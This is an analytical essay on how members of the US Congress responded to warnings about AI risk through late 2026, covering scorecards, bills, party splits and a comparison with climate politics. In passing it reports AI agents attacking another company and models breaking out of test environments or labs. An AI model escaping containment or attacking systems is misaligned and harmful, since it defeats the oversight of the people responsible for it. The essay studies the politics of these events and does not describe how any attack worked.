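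The endorsements add less support to the warning than one might expect from their number. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic, where they would have heard the same arguments and seen many of the same results, so they count as closer to one source than three. The endorsements from outside the company add a little more. Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at the government's AI testing center, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton said 10 percent was a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, but he had been giving such warnings since 2023, so his support was little surprise to people who followed the subject.

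The summer's incidents were real evidence, and some members responded at once. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill appeared the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California cited the hacking when they urged companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). If the incidents alone had been enough, most members would have spoken in late July or August. Being away from Washington does not explain their silence, because the House was also away during the week of Coxon's post.

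Congress reacted more widely to Coxon's resignation than to the July letter, which had more than 1,100 signatures, later about 1,400, from people at several companies. By any count of independent sources, the letter should have carried more weight. Part of the difference is content, since the signatories asked for tools to control the pace of development, while Coxon said that people might die. A story about one person is also easier to remember and repeat than a list of names, which is how Kuran and Sunstein explain the start of many alarms. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for *The Wall Street Journal*, said this warning broke through because of its severity, the recent hacking incidents and Coxon's departure from the industry.

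Members gave different reasons for their concern. Sanders and Casar cited the insiders, and Sanders stressed that "the very people building this technology" had admitted the danger. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of AI agents to cause havoc online. They were presumably referring to other people's doubts, since they had introduced their own bill in 2025. Trahan mentioned both the resignations and the models breaking out of their labs. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," but he described the Senate bill as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," not the loss of control that Coxon had in mind.

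### Briefers, colleagues and voters

Legislators' best documented contact with briefers came after the alarm had begun. According to LaCasse, OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices on September 9, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation." By September 10, companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate draft. Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties the following week with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on AI risk), and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

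None of these contacts can explain the statements members made on Wednesday morning. They could explain some later statements, and they probably affected members' choice of remedy more than their alarm. Klobuchar told Gold that "we need to act now and not wait," which resembles OpenAI's email, but politicians often say "act now" about other issues. Briefings from earlier years are harder to rule out as a source of the alarm.

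There is little evidence that members of Congress copied their views from one another. Nobody quoted in the coverage credited a colleague for their view of the danger, as a British peer had credited Baroness Harding in January, but people who copy seldom say so. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI that week, but they share a bill and may have coordinated. Members did have many chances to copy, because dozens spoke over three days and they could read each other's posts even though most were not in the same building.

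The doubters' behavior reveals more about pressure to agree. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously, while Johnson, Michael and Sacks said so openly. One would expect this if expressing doubt had become risky among Democrats but remained safe among Republicans, whose president had dismissed the warning. A single anonymous lawmaker is weak evidence, though, and may have wanted anonymity mainly to speak rudely about a colleague's favorite witness.

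The four explanations leave out voters. Some members may have spoken because their constituents were concerned about AI, not because they had learned from Coxon or were copying colleagues. Many constituents must have contributed to the more than 100 million views, and House members were at home that week, eight weeks before an election. Bill Foster, a Democrat who wants a select committee, said that AI was "consistently one of the top issues" when he talked to voters.

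### Party

The response split by party from the start. The division already existed before September, when a reporter for the Washington news site NOTUS tried to record every member's view of AI and got strikingly partisan results. Most Republicans favored light regulation, with Hawley among the exceptions, and one Democrat, Seth Magaziner, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, described Trump as dismissing concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with the industry's own leaders.

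Party leaders do not seem to have started the Democratic response. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, was still undecided about a select committee after dozens of members had spoken, and he did not point to Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work until the following Monday. But Democrats had a partisan reason to speak out. Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing for four years, and several members described AI as a task for 2027 if Democrats won.

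Republicans Cruz, Hawley, Luna and Moran had all spoken before Trump said on Thursday that he was not concerned. Hawley, Kennedy and Tillis did not adopt his position after his "hoax" post. The post may still have discouraged many Republicans who had not yet commented from speaking, but that would leave no record. The Republicans who did speak mostly wanted milder remedies than the Democrats did. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish," and Kennedy wanted companies, not the government, to control the kill switch.

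### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these observations fit more than one explanation, and the public record cannot choose between them. Other records could.

| What happened | Explanations it fits | Data that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens spoke within three days | Shared evidence, copying, voters, a common news story | The time of each member's first post, and which colleagues' posts the office had already shared |
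| Members demanded action after OpenAI's email | The email worked, or both were reactions to Coxon | The list of recipients, compared with similar offices that got no email |
| Most who spoke were Democrats | Party cues, earlier views, briefers who know more Democrats | Each member's statements before September 8, and leaders' messages to members |
| Democratic doubt was anonymous | Most Democrats agreed, or doubters feared disapproval | A confidential survey during the same week |

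Timestamps would allow a test of copying. Suppose a researcher records, for each hour after Coxon's post, the chance that a member who has been silent so far speaks up:

chance of speaking = a × news coverage + b × share of close colleagues who have spoken + c × share of all members who have spoken

Close colleagues might be those from the same state or committee. All members face the same news each hour, so if b is clearly above zero, members are responding to people they know and not only to the headlines. But two members from the same state may speak at the same time because their voters called on the same afternoon, a weakness in the test that Zelizer's randomized briefings avoided.

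Members' earlier statements would show how much effect Coxon's warning had. If most of those who spoke had already called for AI rules, he gave them an occasion to speak. If most had never mentioned losing control of AI, he changed what members were willing to say, and perhaps what they thought. Rozen's description suggests something in between, but nobody seems to have published a count.

Members' posts are timestamped and mostly stay online, so a researcher could still collect them and check whether each member had expressed the same worry in earlier speeches. Staff calendars, phone logs and the list of offices OpenAI emailed are private, and neither Congress nor the company has to release them.

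## The record over time: 2023 to late 2026

A week of statements can't show how long concern about AI lasts. Concern had already surged in Washington and London in 2023 and receded in 2025, and many of the same people and offices were involved in both. Their record shows how much of the earlier concern led to laws and institutions.

### The surge of 2023 and early 2024

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models. Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later, and Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around that time. OpenAI openly favored licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

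In the Senate, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. It held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and union leaders. Even though concern was at its height, the group's most specific request in its May 2024 report was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. The group left most rulemaking to the committees.

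Four other senators went further on safety. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the working group a plan for federal oversight of the most advanced models, covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the plan into a bill, which Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

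House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of the year. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, told NOTUS that all 24 had backed the recommendations and that there was "a real bipartisan push to do something." Seth Magaziner recalled that when he arrived in the House in 2023, the outgoing speaker, Nancy Pelosi, told him AI was the most important issue Congress would face.

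### The turn to competition in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit." Vice President JD Vance told attendees that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a narrower focus on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. CSIS says the international meetings of this period moved toward sovereignty, investment and adoption.

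Much of this shift happened because new people took office. Biden and Sunak had set up the two institutes, and their successors renamed them. Trump's officials had not shared Biden's worries in the first place. Britain's Labour government postponed the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models, which looks more like a change of mind, though governments also postpone promises they still believe in.

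Most members of Congress who had worried about AI risk continued to. On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate, which would create a program to test advanced AI at the Department of Energy. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from his predecessor's approach. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had spent the spring trying to stop states from regulating AI. According to Transformer, the committee had rewritten a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation so that states wanting federal broadband money would have to comply. The full Senate had then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

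State legislators also kept proposing AI safety bills, but milder ones. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states had shifted from liability toward transparency. Bills in California, New York and Michigan proposed making large developers publish their safety protocols. California enacted its version on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill.

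### The return of concern in 2026

Concern returned at least five months before Coxon's post, first among people who had dismissed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He thinks it was most noticeable among senior Trump officials, who had spent months playing down security risks and trying to override state safety laws. In June Trump signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies.

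House committees also approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) listed only one AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections, a fairly toothless one about electricity costs.

The White House's words and actions then moved in opposite directions. Trump called the danger of extinction a hoax in September, and in November a reporter still described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December a White House group called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration as already requiring,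 in effect, approval before a model's release. Officials' public positions usually go further than their actions, but here the government's actions went further than the president's public position, so a researcher working only from speeches would have misjudged the administration.

### What each turn left behind

| Product of the concern | What happened in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
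| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Trump revoked it | Its computing threshold survives in state legislation |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Trump's officials renamed it CAISI | Still operating, but in June it still had no basis in statute |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Ministers renamed it and narrowed its work | Still testing models |
| House task force's 85 recommendations, 2024 | Congress acted on a minority of them | Some reappear in new bills |
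| Romney and Reed's bill, 2024 | It expired when that Congress ended in January | No successor under the same name |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | They introduced it in September | Still waiting for a vote in September |
| State laws on frontier developers | California and New York passed the first | Three by June |

Both institutes outlived the governments that created them, though most of those governments' language on AI risk did not. The American institute is the more fragile. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a House draft would write CAISI into law, using text from an older bipartisan bill. Until Congress does this, a commerce secretary can easily change the center's name and purpose. Its staff were even less secure, and the first director left within weeks of Trump's inauguration.

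Some technical ideas lasted longer than the policies that introduced them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. State legislators later required similar documents, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on such frameworks despite the shift in political mood. Legislators who distrust regulation can accept such a rule more easily because the companies have already agreed to the practice.

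Congress produced less. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, looking ahead to the 2026 midterms, found that legislators had not yet addressed most of the task force's recommendations, although 100 members had joined an AI caucus. The Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, became law after a House vote of 409 to 2. It addresses a harm that had already happened to identifiable people, and hardly anyone was willing to argue against it.

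### Three scorecards

Several people have tried to record where every member of Congress stands. In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 members took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

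Roe saw no clear party divide in who took AGI seriously. Most of the members with the strongest worries about existential risk were Democrats, while members of both parties talked a great deal about China. Roe calls the scores noisy and the exercise subjective. Spot checks found few invented quotations, which are a risk when a model is asked for evidence about an obscure member.

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS collected statements and bills, sorted members as critical of AI, positive or mixed, and emailed every member to ask whether the label was fair. Mathur reported having enough material to label 256 members, though the article's party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the other's majority view.

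In response to the emails, ten members gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and anxious Democratic press staff began contacting Mathur to say that "critical" was too simple. As a result, about a dozen Democrats moved from critical to mixed. Without those changes, the critical share of Democrats would be about two-thirds instead of nearly 60 percent. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted a warmer label.

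One of the Democrats who moved was Dave Min, who had feared at the April roundtable that AI could leave "a revolution on our hands." His office's reply praised "tremendous innovation" before mentioning challenges. Min may believe both things. But labels that members approve themselves reflect how they want to appear to a reporter, and in June many Democrats didn't want to appear hostile to AI. Three months later, dozens of them were calling for urgent action.

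*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) built on Roe's work. Claude again did the first round of grading. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator, changing a few, but checked the House less thoroughly. By this count, 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously, earning an A or a B. Amram thinks congressional action in 2027 is achievable and found the totals encouraging. This is no reason to distrust them, but ideally the only human grader would not be someone hoping for a high number.

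| | January 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the member take AGI seriously? | Is the member positive or critical about AI? | Does the member take catastrophic risk seriously? |
| Members covered | The Congress then sitting | About 256 with enough material | The Congress that meets in January 2027 |
| Graders | Two AI models, with spot checks | A reporter, then the members themselves | An AI model, with a human check mainly of senators |
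| Main result | About 20 | Views mostly follow party | 162 |

### Why 162 minus 20 means very little

The January figure counts members who took AGI seriously, while the November figure counts those worried about AI. This is one of several reasons the figures don't show that 142 members became worried in ten months. About a third of the 21 members named on Roe's list seemed to care mainly about beating China to AGI, including Eric Burlison, who later chaired the April roundtable. They would count in January but quite possibly not in November. A senator who fears AI-designed viruses but thinks AGI is a fantasy could count in November but not in January.

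The members differ too. Roe graded the Congress elected in 2024, and Amram graded the one elected in November 2026, when many seats changed hands. Part of any difference therefore comes from voters replacing members rather than from members being persuaded.

Even with the same question and the same members, a count of public statements would rise when members had more occasions to speak. Suppose the same 200 members were privately worried in January and November. If a tenth of them had said so publicly by January and four-fifths by November, an accurate scorecard would have counted 20 and then 160, almost exactly the real figures. The counts fit unchanged beliefs as well as they fit widespread changes of mind, so they don't show which happened.

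Small grading errors also matter more when a view is rare. If 20 of 535 members hold it and a grader wrongly assigns it to 5 percent of the other 515, the list gains about 26 false names, which make up more than half of it. The same error rate would do much less harm to a list of 162.

Finally, scores based on everything members have ever said rise easily but hardly ever fall. A senator who warned of catastrophe in 2023 and has since lost interest keeps the same grade unless somebody looks for signs of a retreat. Such scorecards would have missed the turn in 2025, because members mostly just stopped talking about the risk.

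The material these projects have already gathered would be enough for a fair comparison. A researcher could take the members who served throughout, split their dated statements at January 2026, hide the dates and names, and have the same graders score both halves by the same rules. To separate changes in members' views from changes in the occasions on which they spoke, the researcher could compare only statements made in similar settings, such as answers at hearings.

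### Members who moved and members who didn't

Individual careers are less ambiguous evidence than totals, but there are few to examine. Ted Cruz shows the largest apparent change, from an opponent of state AI rules in 2025 to an alarmed negotiator of the Senate's bill on catastrophic risks in September 2026. His focus on biological and nuclear threats fits an interest in national security better than a new fear of AI. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a senator who wants one federal rule in place of 50 state ones could have supported both the moratorium and the bill, but his alarm was new.

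**Nathaniel Moran**, a Texas Republican, gradually shifted from stressing the race with China at the June 2025 hearing to sponsoring the kill-switch bill with Ted Lieu in July 2026. In November he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, whose founders said the summer's incidents had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In December Moran argued that to win in 2028, Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. His concerns about the risks and about votes may both be sincere.

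Lori Trahan changed her position on remedies. In June 2026 she and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping rules, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

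The two members returned in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, it overrode new state laws only on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. By December, Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. Each step of the retreat on state laws followed criticism from Trahan's own side, so pressure from allies is a likelier cause than anything she learned about AI.

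In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte discussed catastrophic risk alongside clear rules for developers and American leadership when he described the July bill. His 2026 position doesn't imply a change of view, since he had led the House task force in 2024. **Don Beyer**, a member of the same task force, told NOTUS how much he had enjoyed its bipartisanship, then helped write the most demanding House proposal of 2026 and co-chaired the new caucus. **Hawley** has been about as steady. He and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, a testing program in 2025, and a vote on that program in 2026. Their efforts continued under two presidents and through both turns.

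These members are not a representative sample, because reporters and researchers notice people who act. Those whose emphasis stayed the same were working on AI before alarm about it spread, and the others changed their emphasis after incidents or under pressure from allies. None publicly credited a colleague with influencing their views.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Within days of the election they were planning many bills on AI and data centers, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). By early December three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government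 block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call leaving those state laws in place a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
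| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval | Models must meet government standards |
| Speed of AI development | No direct limits | No direct limits | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but the bill's weakness is that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, after the next presidential election.

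The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same demanding text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments," and Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts." Maloy, a Utah Republican, didn't mention escapes or extinction. She wanted companies to show that "they've done their homework" and states to keep room for their own safeguards.

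Several Democrats also want a special committee. Ben Ray Luján proposed a bipartisan one in the Senate in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper raised the idea again on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership. He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems by themselves (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

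Van Hollen had already put AI at the center of his campaign, saying, "We need a Senate that's equal to the AI age" (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). In reply to Hickenlooper, he promised mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also argued for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

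A leadership race gives senators an unusual reason to state a position, because two candidates are competing for the same votes. Amram gives Van Hollen an A and Schumer a B, but the race will produce more quotations from both. It may also tie the subject to one party. Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust," which gives Republicans little reason to join.

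Even if Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper expects, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes, including 11 Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. Some of the Republican votes in the House could come from the new caucus, which has seven Republicans among its 26 founding members.

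### The comparison with climate change

People who worry that AI safety will become a partisan cause often have climate change in mind. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned on a promise to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect," and in 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty he had signed. Republican support then declined. When Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman forced a vote on limiting emissions in 2003, six Republicans voted for it. Eight House Republicans backed a similar bill in 2009. In 2022 the largest climate law in American history passed with no Republican votes.

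The early agreement on climate change had required little of legislators. When senators faced the prospect of binding emissions limits in 1997, they voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Both parties were willing to express concern, but neither wanted to accept economic costs that China did not share. The AI consensus of 2023 and 2024 also required little. It produced a declaration, some forums and 85 recommendations, and almost nobody had to vote for a measure that imposed costs. In September 2026 Johnson objected that a moratorium would give China the lead, which is close to the Senate's objection in 1997.

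Party leaders' cues on AI also seem similar to their cues on climate change. Newt Gingrich appeared with Pelosi in a 2008 advertisement calling for action on climate. Three years later, while running for the Republican nomination, he called that appearance the dumbest thing he had done in years. Trump has used the word "hoax" for both climate change and the danger of human extinction from AI. The Republican Vince Fong told NOTUS that the president was "the strongest voice" on why America must lead.

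If AI were simply repeating this history, Republican sponsorship of safety bills should shrink over time. The record is mixed:

- December 2024, the Romney and Reed bill: two Republicans among five sponsors.
- September 2025, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill: one of two.
- July 2026, the FRONTIER Act: three of six, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
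- December 2026, the three current proposals together: one of five lead sponsors.

The last figure could mark the start of a split, or it could reflect Democrats drafting the bills they want just after winning an election. The numbers are too small to tell which. Sponsorship in the new Congress, once bills need Republican votes to pass, will be a better test.

The politics of AI also differ from those of climate change. Oil and coal producers mostly opposed limits on emissions, and they employed many people in states that elect Republicans. AI companies disagree among themselves, and several of their leaders have asked for regulation, whatever their motives. Climate evidence accumulated over decades, while an AI agent's attack on another company can be cited in a bill within days. Such events can reopen a question on which members had already taken sides, and Cruz, Moran and Maloy all moved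 toward safety rules when their president was mocking the fear behind them. By the 2000s, members who denied that people were warming the planet were disputing measurements, whereas a member who doubts that AI will kill everyone is disputing a forecast on which AI researchers themselves disagree.

The two subjects have also begun to merge. Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, complained to NOTUS that some Democrats thought climate concerns "more important than winning the AI race." Data centers use a great deal of electricity, so arguments about them can turn into the old argument about energy. Jacobson and colleagues found that a new subject such as AI can become partisan when it is attached to a policy area where the parties already fight. Voters may resist this, since most people in both parties oppose data centers near their homes.

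Pelosi created a House committee on global warming in 2007, and Republicans abolished it when they took the House in 2011. Democrats set up a similar committee in 2019, which ended after Republicans won the House in 2022. A House or Senate committee on AI could end the same way if one party creates it to show that it can be trusted on the issue. A joint committee established by law would be harder to abolish, because one chamber could not repeal the law alone.
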